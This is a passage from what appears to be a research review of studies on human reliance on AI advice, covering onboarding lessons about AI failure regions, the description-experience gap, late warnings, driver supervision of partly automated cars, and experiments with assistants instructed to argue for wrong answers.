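People with correct lessons scored nine points higher overall than people with incorrect ones (p < 0.01). Learning the lesson may not explain this advantage, because people weren't assigned at random to learn it, and those who did may have been more careful readers. Most of their advantage came from questions they answered themselves, where knowing the AI's weak subjects doesn't help. If they had answered those questions only as well as the others did, they would have scored about 57 overall, and their advantage would have shrunk by roughly two thirds.

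Teaching seemed to help with the questions people answered themselves, where the taught group scored 67.6, about ten points more than either of the other groups. The researchers conclude that the lessons helped people recognize when to answer for themselves. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the LIME group had also practised on nine questions with feedback.

### Half of those didn't follow it far

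The AI was always right or always wrong on a given topic, so anyone who used correct lessons perfectly would have given it only questions on topics where it never failed. They would have scored close to 100 on those questions, perhaps slightly less because the nine lessons left out two of the 11 topics. The 25 people with correct lessons scored 53.4.

Choosing questions for the AI at random would have scored 46.7, since the AI was right on seven of the 15 questions. The 95% confidence interval around 53.4 extends down to 46.7. The published numbers imply that people with correct lessons gave the AI about 61% of the questions it would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong, a difference of only 14 percentage points. If they had given it exactly the seven questions it would get right, and answered the other eight as well as they answered the ones they actually kept, they would have scored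 about 86 overall.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the panel kept their own lessons in front of them, though some may not have looked at it. The two topics missing from the lessons also explain little. On the nine topics the lessons covered, the whole taught group still scored only 51.4 on the questions they gave to the AI.

Perhaps people failed to match the questions to the right lessons. A screenshot of the test shows a question about which of two films came out first. According to the lessons beside it, the AI is good at books and bad at films. One of the films is about golf and is based on a book, so a hurried reader could easily apply the wrong lesson.

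The lessons also didn't specify how bad the AI was. Someone could correctly write "The AI is bad at answering questions about movies" and still suppose that it got four in ten of them right. If that person couldn't find the answer in a passage with a missing sentence, letting the AI try would have seemed sensible.

A competing explanation is that people knew the AI would probably fail but pressed the button anyway to avoid the effort of working out the answer and highlighting it. Both buttons had a ten-second delay, which limited the time saved, but people with correct lessons spent about 32 seconds on each question, so pressing the button could still save time.

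Mozannar and colleagues use effort to explain why the untaught group scored higher than the taught group on questions given to the AI (57.8 against 50.7). The untaught group could see the AI's answer, and when it matched their own, pressing the button to give the AI the question was easier than highlighting the same words. Their score on these questions would then include many answers they had already checked. Taught participants could not see the AI's answer, so if they gave it questions to save effort, they did so without knowing whether it agreed with them.

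The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody asked participants before each question whether they expected the AI to be right. The researchers conclude that people may misapply rules they know and can see on the screen.

The taught and untaught groups had nearly equal overall scores (58.2 and 57.6), but this doesn't show that the teaching was worthless. The untaught group could see the AI's answers, which is a considerable advantage. A fair test would need an untaught group that could not see them, and the experiment didn't have one.

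### Giving people the lesson ready-made

If half of learners write the wrong lesson, the obvious remedy is to write it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IntegrAI, a system that writes the lessons automatically.

It starts from records of how people perform alone and when they choose to use the AI. It then represents each case as a point in a space where similar cases lie close together, and searches for a neighbourhood in which a single instruction, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most errors. The measure for a neighbourhood *N* is:

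gain(N) = sum over cases in N of (loss from people's present habit − loss from following the instruction)

The neighbourhood must be neither too small nor too large, and the researchers can require the instruction to be right for most of the cases in it. The search repeats to find further neighbourhoods. These can differ from the regions where the AI fails. If the AI fails on some kind of case but people already ignore it there, telling them to ignore it gains nothing. The search may also pick out cases where the AI does well and people wrongly ignore it.

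Next, an LLM uses cases from inside and outside each neighbourhood to write a summary that should tell them apart. The system looks for outside cases that fit the summary and inside cases that don't, then has the LLM revise it. In one demonstration, the first summary described a set of images as highways at night. After two rounds, it also mentioned that the roads were uncongested, the feature that set the images apart.

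In each lesson, people answered an example and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw the description of the neighbourhood, the instruction, how accurate people and the AI were there, and a gallery of more examples. Afterwards they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, people looked at 20 blurred photographs of roads and said whether each contained a traffic light, with help from Faster R-CNN, an object-detection model from 2015. In the second, they answered 15 multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. The questions came from five subjects in which GPT-3.5 did much better than its average, five in which it did much worse and four in between. This time everyone could see the AI's answer.

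Some people got recommendations during the task, with or without lessons beforehand. Whenever a case fell in one of the neighbourhoods, the screen showed the instruction and the description beside the AI's answer. On the traffic-light task, another group got shorter lessons on examples chosen by a different method. These lessons included practice and feedback but no descriptions.

| | Traffic lights: accuracy | AI button pressed | Seconds per image | Exam questions: accuracy | AI button pressed | Seconds per question |
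|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | – | 72.9% | – | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 | 52.8% | – | 30.6 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 | 75.0% | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| Full lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 | 74.4% | 40.6% | 21.0 |
| Shorter lessons | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 | – | – | – |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 | 69.8% | 34.2% | 29.5 |
| Full lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 | 73.7% | 34.5% | 22.9 |

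Full lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), and people worked faster. Lessons made no difference on exam questions.

Recommendations during the task did not reliably improve accuracy in either experiment. On traffic lights, people who had both lessons and recommendations pressed the AI button on two thirds of the images, far more than any other group, but were no more accurate than people who had lessons alone. The instructions said to press it only if the AI had helped, so the figure may partly reflect how much credit people gave it. On exam questions, accuracy was five points lower and each question took six seconds longer when people had recommendations without lessons. The researchers call the drop in accuracy weakly significant, but it could well be due to chance (p = 0.10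 after correction).

### What did the traffic-light lessons teach?

Only the full lessons beat the no-lesson group by a statistically significant margin, which the researchers take as a sign that the neighbourhoods mattered. Testing that requires comparing the two kinds of lesson directly, and they differ by just 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and practice with feedback might account for most of the benefit.

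Another reason for doubt is that the descriptions seem too broad to help anyone decide when to ignore the AI. One read "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions", which would fit almost any photograph taken from a car. Others covered scenes by day or night, or with moderate to heavy traffic in any weather.

Participants' own accounts are mixed evidence on whether the taught group followed the lesson. The researchers asked people how they had decided and had GPT-4 summarize the replies. Taught participants mostly spoke of using the AI when they were unsure or the image was hard to see, while untaught participants spoke more of trusting their own judgment. But anyone could learn from a few rounds of practice to consult the AI when the image is hard to see. Some taught participants did mention the type of road and the presence of cars, as the descriptions had.

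The comparison group also had some information about the AI's weaknesses. Before starting, everyone saw a card listing the overall accuracy of people and of the AI, and the AI's accuracy on particular kinds of case. For traffic lights, the card listed the AI's accuracy as 78% overall and 62% on images with one to four traffic lights. People could not tell which images the 62% applied to without first answering the question the AI was there to help with. Still, the experiment measured what lessons add when people already have a card, so it may understate how much lessons help people who have no such information.

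### Why the exam lessons made no difference

Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons for the exam result. First, GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so people had little to gain by ignoring it. Second, its answers came with one-sentence explanations, some of which stated that the question couldn't be answered from the information given. Those statements warned people about the specific question they were working on. Consistent with this, people without lessons already did slightly better than the AI alone.

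Stringham and colleagues suspect the descriptions are at fault. On mathematics questions from the same benchmark, again answered by GPT-3.5, this method's descriptions scored only 2.4 out of 5 for how well they matched the known failure regions, while descriptions produced by simply asking GPT-4o scored about 4.5. Stringham and colleagues think even descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important and can mislead.

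This may be part of the answer, but the lessons graded 2.4 were not the ones people actually got. Stringham and colleagues set the method to look only for the AI's failures, whereas the original lessons also took account of people's habits. Most of the original exam descriptions were clear enough, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience." The worst, which covered "various questions on different topics" from algebra to public relations, was no vaguer than the traffic-light descriptions. Accuracy rose on the traffic-light task even though its lessons were vaguer, so vagueness can't explain why accuracy didn't rise on the exam task.

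The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the lessons. The difference between the exam groups with and without lessons was −0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +4.

The researchers didn't test what people had learned, so nobody knows whether people failed to learn the exam lessons or learned them and didn't use them. In a partial replication by Stringham and colleagues, the same descriptions improved people's predictions of GPT-3.5's errors. This suggests that the original online workers learned the lessons but didn't use them, though the evidence is weak because the replication's participants may have learned more than they did.

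### Reading, practice and feedback

Newer work suggests that how people are taught affects what they do as well as what they know. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of introducing people to an AI partner in a fast-paced surveillance task. People who learned from documentation adopted good strategies fastest but became too cautious to score highly. People who learned by working with the AI picked up much of the same information by observation and took more risks, but felt they understood its internal workings less well. The researchers recommend combining documentation with structured training and free exploration.

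Feedback after the lesson may matter too. Participants in the 2021 experiment got none during the test, because the researchers didn't expect it to be available in real use, so anyone who applied a lesson to the wrong questions couldn't find out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports a reanalysis of 74 experiments in which people worked with AI. Most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. People and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone when experiments combined explanations with feedback, but worse when they gave explanations without it. The experiments differed in many other ways, so feedback may not be the cause.

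Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, gave people both feedback and information about where the AI errs. The 272 participants, all US adults, judged whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from a random forest, a conventional machine-learning model, that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes and used it to sort cases into groups. One set of participants saw, with each prediction, how accurate the AI had been on similar people. Everyone had ten practice cases and learned after every decision whether it was right.

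Seeing the AI's accuracy on similar cases improved people's decisions, even though the researchers had deliberately made that figure misleadingly high for half of the AI's errors. People who saw it became better at telling when to follow the AI, slightly more so than those who saw the AI's stated confidence. They did not have to remember a lesson or work out which cases it covered, because the relevant figure came with each case.

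## Being told about errors and meeting them in use

Someone who has read where an AI errs keeps learning about it while using it, because each answer is new evidence of how good it is. If the AI errs rarely, most of that evidence is favourable. A doctor may read in the manual that the readmission classifier fails on young patients with low blood pressure, and then see it classify many patients correctly. Her experience will seem to contradict the manual, although both are accurate. Research on risky choice suggests that her experience will often influence her more than the manual does.

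### The description-experience gap

People choose differently when they read about a risk than when they learn about it from outcomes, a difference psychologists call the *description-experience gap*. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates it with a childhood vaccine. Parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine. A doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure. The parents and the doctor may disagree about vaccination because the parents give the rare event more weight.

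In one experiment, 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of gambles. Half of them read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see what each one paid, and then picked one to play for money. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among the students who read the description, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Across six such problems, the share choosing the option with the better average differed between the groups by 36 percentage points. The differences all fitted a pattern in which people act as if they give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they sample them. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description-experience gap in risky choice*, point out that the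 evidence for overweighting comes mainly from studies that used descriptions.

Small samples are one cause. The typical student looked at only 15 outcomes, about seven per button, and 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected then gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13.

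The other cause is recency, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes, so recency can lead people to neglect it even after long experience.

Researchers disagree about how much the second cause adds. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report Fox and Hadar's objection that the gap comes from sampling error, since people can hardly give due weight to something they haven't seen. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain the gap. Even if it did, people who use an AI would still give too little weight to errors they hadn't seen.

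### Twenty good answers

Suppose one patient in 14 is young with low blood pressure, and the classifier is wrong about 70% of these patients and right about everyone else. It then fails on 5% of all patients. The chance that a doctor sees 20 patients without a failure is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

More than a third of doctors would therefore see no failures in their first 20 patients, and another 38% would see exactly one. A doctor would need 59 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even for a doctor with years of experience, the last five predictions would all have been right 77% of the time.

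This assumes that she notices every failure. But she has to wait up to a month to learn whether a patient comes back, and some patients may go to another hospital. If she notices only half of the failures, the chance that all 20 predictions seem correct rises to about 60%.

The good run shouldn't make the doctor take the warning any less seriously. Only one or two of the 20 patients are likely to be in the failure region, and the classifier's success with the rest is no evidence of how well it does there. But she may form one overall impression of the classifier instead of judging it separately for the two kinds of patient, and 20 good predictions would improve that impression.

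### Warnings that come late

Many people first read about an AI's weaknesses after using it happily for months. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether it matters if a warning comes before or after experience. Participants chose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Half of the participants read a warning about this chance before they started, and the rest read it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true from the beginning.

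From the 51st choice, both groups had the same warning. In the second of the five experiments, the screen also showed what the other button would have paid, so both groups had seen the same outcomes too. An ideal reasoner would therefore have behaved the same way in either group. But the late warning had less effect, even though it was more recent. Over the last 50 choices, people warned early pressed the risky button 53% of the time, compared with 80% for people warned late. A third experiment postponed any loss until the end, so nobody experienced one during the task, and the results were similar (46% and 71%).

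The researchers estimate that habits formed over the first 50 choices accounted for nearly four fifths of the difference immediately after the late warning, but only 10% to 30% of it over all the remaining choices. The rest was a lasting difference in how willing people were to take the risk.

In the fourth experiment, people watched 50 pairs of outcomes before they began to choose. The timing of the warning then made no significant difference, and even people who had read it at the outset pressed the risky button 77% of the time. In the fifth, people read a full description of both options, saw no outcomes, and committed to 100 plays. They took the risky option only about a quarter of the time. Seeing 50 safe outcomes seems to have undone much of the warning's effect, though comparing separate experiments is less reliable than comparing groups within one. It may therefore be a bad idea to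 follow a lesson on where an AI fails with a demonstration in which it gets everything right. Users would probably do better to start making decisions while the warning is fresh.

In 1995, US regulators ordered their strongest warning for cisapride, a digestive drug. Barron and colleagues also report that use then fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among repeat users. But repeat users may have had better reasons to stay on the drug, so the controlled experiments are more persuasive.

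The buttons differ from an AI adviser in two ways. The risky button was the better bet by about 1.5 cents a press, so people who kept pressing it weren't clearly making a mistake. The warning also applied equally to every press, whereas a user warned about an AI's failure region can keep most of the AI's benefits by being careful only there. That might make the warning easier to accept or to forget.

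### When a stated figure works

Descriptions can change reliance considerably when they cover every case. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked people to read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers selected these guesses from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts. They told only some participants how accurate it was.

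People who didn't know the accuracy of the worst AI ended up less accurate than they had been alone. People who did know relied on it less and did not lose accuracy. With the best AI, people improved on their own guesses and relied on it to a similar extent whether or not they knew its accuracy. Knowing an AI's accuracy helped when it corrected a mistaken expectation, and the researchers attribute the undue reliance to people expecting the weaker AIs to be more accurate than they were.

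Such a figure is easy to apply. It covered all five transcripts, so nobody had to work out which ones it applied to. It was also extreme, since an AI that is right 20% of the time on a question with three possible answers does worse than guessing. A warning about a failure region, by contrast, has to change what people do in some cases while they keep seeing the AI succeed in others.

### Drivers and what the car can do

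Drivers of partly automated cars learn about the car's limits from a dealer or a manual, and then from driving it. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) separated these two sources of information. In the study, 96 drivers in Virginia used a modified 2015 Infiniti that could steer and keep its distance from the car ahead, but needed constant supervision. For half of the drivers, the car stayed in the centre of its lane and managed most curves. For the other half, it occasionally drifted from side to side and needed help on curves.

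The researchers varied the drivers' training independently of which car they drove. Some drivers heard that they might have to intervene in rare circumstances, where lane markings were worn. Others heard that they would probably have to intervene and that the car might also have trouble on curves. Half of the drivers therefore got a description that didn't match their car.

During about 45 minutes on public roads, drivers who had heard the favourable description had roughly three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time (odds ratio 3.1, 95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3). The car's actual capability made no detectable difference. The estimate is imprecise, but it is a useful counterexample to the idea that experience always overrides what people have been told, because the description still seems to have shaped what these drivers did even though they could feel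 the car drift. Both descriptions named places where the car might struggle, but the reported results cover only how much drivers held the wheel overall, so they can't show whether drivers took more care in those places.

The drivers then moved to a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched videos. On the seventh of 12 runs, the researchers staged an emergency. In one version, a safety driver in the back seat used a hidden second steering wheel to take the car over the lane marking. In the other, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a slow one. The training did not significantly change how quickly drivers dealt with the emergency. Several drivers saw the slow vehicle but didn't brake, because they wanted to find out what their car would do.

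After one emergency, drivers' odds of keeping their hands off the wheel fell by about half, and during videos they spent eight percentage points less of the time looking away from the road. This happened even though the researchers had told them to expect no more planned surprises. Their stated trust in the steering didn't change significantly, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the change in behavior. Every driver went through an emergency, so some of that change could have come from spending longer on the track.

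Experience can also correct beliefs formed from a bad description. Russell and colleagues summarize a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers read a correct description, an idealized one that left out the system's failures, or one that included problems that never occurred. Their mental models became more accurate as they drove, but the description they read first had a lasting effect on their trust and acceptance.

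This is a good outcome for a driver who has read about problems that don't exist. But drivers can't tell from their own driving whether a problem they haven't met is a real limit or doesn't exist, so the same process could also weaken the effect of accurate warnings.

### Assistants that were always wrong

Earlier experiments, including work by Yin and colleagues in 2019, found that people rely more on AI systems described as more accurate. Others found the same for systems that people saw perform well. These experiments mostly used fixed advice, such as a single recommended answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can talk to the AI.

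Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the assistant was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and the participants were US psychology students. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The instructions warned all participants that the assistant might not always be correct and told them to think critically.

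The table gives the share of people who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Final question | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Felt least sure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Felt least sure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Most confident, and right | 67% | – | 21% |
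| 3 | No | Most confident, and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | Confident, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | Confident, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | – |

In the third experiment, which assigned people to feedback at random, feedback changed which assistants they followed. Among participants who had conversations with an assistant, those who learned the right answers followed a previously helpful assistant far more often than an unhelpful one (67% against 21%). Those who got no feedback followed the unhelpful one slightly more often (48% against 38%), but that difference could easily be chance. Other participants got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. They were much harder to sway, but feedback had a similar effect on them. With feedback, 25% followed helpful hints and 6% followed unhelpful ones, compared with 19% and 16% without it.

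The gap between what people thought of the assistant and what they did was clearest in the first experiment. People who had the unhelpful assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still followed it on the final question. Even without knowing any physics, they would have done better to choose the answer it argued against, because the question had only two answers and the assistant had been wrong four times out of four.

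Two features of the experiment make the 61% less surprising. First, the final question was the one each person had felt least sure about, with an average confidence of about 21%, so many were not very attached to their first answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% of people would have switched by chance. On earlier questions, which people felt surer about, the share who gave in to the unhelpful assistant had fallen from 56% to 35%. Second, people rated the assistant at the end, after they had seen whether the fifth answer was right. Some may have thought better of it when they decided to follow it, though by then they had seen it fail four times in a row.

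Without feedback, people often resisted individual false claims but didn't draw a conclusion about the assistant. In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted the helpful assistant's answer 83% of the time and the unhelpful assistant's answer 53% of the time. This difference had vanished by the final question. They also correctly estimated that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to judge the assistant unreliable without outside confirmation. Users therefore can't be counted on to find failure regions for themselves, because they can reject several bad answers of the same kind without forming a rule about them.

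Feedback also made people more likely to accept the assistant's first error. In the third experiment, the assistant's final answer was always wrong. People who knew from feedback that it had been right four times accepted this answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% of people who used the same assistant without feedback. With about 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A run of safe outcomes had a similar effect in the button experiments.

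The fourth experiment used US adults recruited online and compared GPT-5, a 2025 model, with human advisers. In the first conversation, when the AI had no track record, 83% of participants who disagreed with it switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser. The researchers think people's trust in these assistants starts high and mostly falls, and that it falls only when they find out about errors. If so, a warning about where an AI errs has to overcome trust that users have before any good experience with it.

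The results may overstate how persuasive ordinary mistakes are, because the models were instructed to argue a case and participants earned nothing for being right. But the task was also easier than learning where an AI errs, since the unhelpful assistant was wrong about everything. People needed to learn only that one fact, and without feedback they didn't act even on it.

### What each kind of warning can teach

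Users can learn from a description about failures that they haven't met and may not meet for months. The description can cover how often the AI errs, which kinds of case are affected and how far the problem extends. Users learn these things slowly from experience, if at all. The doctor in the example would need to see about 14 patients to meet one in the region, and she would need to meet several such patients to learn that the classifier is usually wrong about them. She would also need to find out what had happened to each one. She could read a description in a minute, but its effect may fade while the AI keeps doing well.

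Experiencing a failure can change people's behaviour quickly, as the staged emergencies did, but people may take the wrong lesson from it. The drivers whose car left its lane could have concluded that it fails in that spot, that it fails when they look away, or that it is generally unreliable. They need a description of when the car fails to know which is right. This is a reason to tell users about the region where an AI errs and then have them make decisions on practice cases that include failures there, with feedback. A trainer who picks the cases can show users in ten minutes failures that ordinary use might take a year to reveal. The trainer should also include successes from outside the region, or users may come to distrust the AI everywhere.

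Researchers have not tested directly enough whether being told about an AI's errors changes reliance differently from meeting them in use. The workers who inspected objects with Marvin learned its failure region from outcomes alone. Mozannar and colleagues' lessons combined practice, feedback and descriptions, so their results can't show what each part contributed. Jones and colleagues varied the AI's track record but never told anyone where it would fail. In the driving study, every participant both heard a description and met an emergency.

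A direct test would give everyone the same accurate description of a failure region in an AI's advice. One group would read the description and then work through 20 cases without a failure. A second would read it and then meet two failures inside the region. A third would see the same 20 good answers as the first group but read the description only afterwards. The researchers would then compare how often each group accepted the AI's later answers inside and outside the region. If good answers outside the region made people accept more answers inside it, that would be evidence that people form a single judgment of the AI's reliability, and that an accurate warning loses its effect even when nothing has contradicted it.

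## Recognizing that the present case is one the AI gets wrong

A doctor who remembers the warning about young patients with low blood pressure still has to notice that her patient is one of them while she is thinking about his breathing, his medicines and whether anyone is at home to look after him.

An error-prediction test removes much of this difficulty by prompting people to consider whether the AI will be wrong. Stringham and colleagues asked people only whether they would use an AI on a question, and some still applied the wrong lesson. The doctor gets no such prompt on a ward round, so her score on the test probably overstates how often she will recognize these patients.

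### Hits, misses and false alarms

Recognition is a detection problem, like looking for tumours on a scan. The doctor can suspect a patient who is in the failure region (a hit), fail to suspect one who is (a miss), or suspect one who isn't (a false alarm). Let *h* be the share of the region's cases that she suspects and *f* the share of all other cases that she wrongly suspects. If she overrides the AI whenever she is suspicious, and the cases she picks are typical, her accuracy in the running example is:

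accuracy = 0.82 + 0.09*h* − 0.16*f*

As before, 0.82 is the figure for accepting everything, and 0.09 is the gain from overriding throughout the region. The 0.16 is the share of cases outside the region (80%) times the AI's 20-point advantage over her.

| Region's cases spotted | Other cases wrongly suspected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 91.0% |
| Half | None | 86.5% |
| Half | 10% | 84.9% |
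| Half | 30% | 81.7% |

Spotting half of the region's cases and wrongly suspecting a tenth of the others therefore reduces the ideal 91% to about 85%, which is two thirds of the benefit gone. With 30% false alarms, she does slightly worse than a doctor who never heard the warning. Suspicion pays in this example only if she is at least 1.8 times as likely to suspect a case inside the region as one outside it. (If suspicion leads only to a second look, a false alarm costs time and may not cost accuracy.)

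In *Watch For Failing Objects*, an experiment on autonomous cars, participants had a high rate of true positives, but their many false positives lowered their overall performance. The researchers conclude that the AI's faulty assessments influenced participants even though they had full access to the truth.

False alarms matter more when the region is rare. Suppose it contains only 2% of cases and everything else stays the same. If a doctor spots half of those cases and wrongly suspects a tenth of the others, then in every 100 cases she will have about ten false alarms for each case she correctly suspects. Her accuracy falls from 93.7% to 92.2%. To benefit from the warning, she would have to wrongly suspect fewer than about 2.3% of the cases outside the region. She might reasonably ignore the warning unless cases in the region are very easy to recognize or errors there do much more harm than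 an unnecessary override.

### What makes a region hard to recognize

Bansal and colleagues varied which objects Marvin, the simulated AI inspector in their game, got wrong. They hired 25 workers for each version. In one comparison, Marvin erred either on one combination of two features, such as red squares, or on two such combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Different workers got equivalent rules built from different features, so that one eye-catching colour or shape couldn't determine the result. Workers scored higher when there was only one combination to find.

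Participants generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules for when the AI erred. But for a given number of features, they scored higher when the rule named more of them, which the researchers attributed to the errors becoming more specific. A rule for when an AI errs can therefore be long and still be easy to learn. Several unrelated rules seem to be harder to learn.

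The researchers also varied how predictable Marvin's errors were. At the game's rates of 4 cents gained for accepting a right answer and 16 lost for a wrong one, accepting had these average values:

| Marvin's error rate inside the region | Error rate outside | Average value of accepting inside | Average value of accepting outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | 4 cents |
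| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | 1 cent |

In the first three versions, the share of workers who chose the best action rose to 100% with practice. In the last version, where Marvin could err on any object, it stayed close to 50%.

Errors outside the region make the rule harder to find, since each one looks like evidence against it. The payments may also have given workers less reason to keep trying, because a worker who gave up and pressed "Compute" for every object lost only 1 cent on average for each object outside the region, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. Bansal and colleagues also point out that with a 70% error rate there were more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. Some of this distrust was sensible, because overriding Marvin inside the region was still the better choice even though it was now right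 on 30% of the objects there.

The workers had to discover the region from outcomes. Once someone knows that Marvin fails on small circles, they can easily see whether an object is a small circle. The game is therefore good evidence about which regions people can learn, but only indirect evidence about which ones they can recognize after hearing a description. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

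Outside the game, the features that matter may not be visible. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch, where cases that differ for the AI look the same to the user. For example, the readmission classifier might fail on patients whose blood pressure came from a badly calibrated machine. The doctor could know this and still be unable to tell which readings were affected.

Similar trouble can arise when an AI is used on cases unlike those in its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. A classifier trained on patients in a city hospital may do badly in a rural clinic, and the doctor there has probably never seen the training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that experiments should include such cases, because the AI is less accurate on them and people have more to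 contribute.

In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin studied what people do with unfamiliar cases. According to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), people relied on the AI more when cases differed from its training data, although it was less accurate on them. Perhaps they didn't notice the difference. Or they may have noticed that the cases were odd, felt less sure of their own answers, and leaned on the AI for that reason.

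### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Cars allow an unusually clear test of recognition, because cameras can record whether the driver looked at what the car couldn't handle. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), Volvo employees supervised a specially equipped Volvo on a Swedish test track. For 30 minutes, it steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h, almost faultlessly. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car.

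In the two relevant experiments, the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. The 76 drivers had a chance to see the obstacle about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it again. They later had about three seconds to steer or brake. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the obstacle.

Sixteen drivers had read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their duty to supervise it at all times. The other 60 had a 30-minute lesson, usually between one day and two weeks before the drive. They learned that the car does not detect objects on the road. They also watched videos of risky situations, and the lesson covered one in which the driver has to brake or steer because the car has missed an obstacle.

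For these 60 drivers, the garbage bag was plainly one of the cases the system gets wrong. The inflatable car was less clear, since they had just watched the Volvo keep its distance from another car for half an hour. One driver who crashed gave that as a reason for trusting the Volvo. But this ambiguity can't explain the crashes, because the drivers who had taken the lesson hit the bag as often as they hit the inflatable car (8 of 30 in each case). Among the drivers who had only read the manual, 5 of 16 hit the bag.

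We don't know how many drivers would have crashed without any instruction. In the first experiment, another 30 drivers heard that the car was designed to drive itself the whole way, but their car braked for the obstacle by itself, so their results aren't comparable.

Most of the drivers who crashed were looking at the road. The car reminded drivers who looked away too long, and the five who crashed after reading the manual all watched the road throughout the last five seconds. Of the 16 who crashed after the lesson, six glanced away during those seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who took the same lesson without it.

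Perception is still part of the problem. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle at the first opportunity, though the video showed them looking towards it. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) analysed the whole drive for 54 of the drivers and found three patterns of behaviour associated with crashing. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes these as looking at the road too little, staring at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% looked at the road too little.

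Expectation seems to have mattered more. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act, although they had learned otherwise. Their trust in the car to handle the obstacle averaged 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 among the other drivers. They gave these ratings after the event, when "I trusted the car" was an obvious explanation, so the ratings may exaggerate the difference. But one driver's account of the moment is harder to dismiss: "At first I thought, no it might handle this". This driver had seen the obstacle and was considering whether the car would deal with it.

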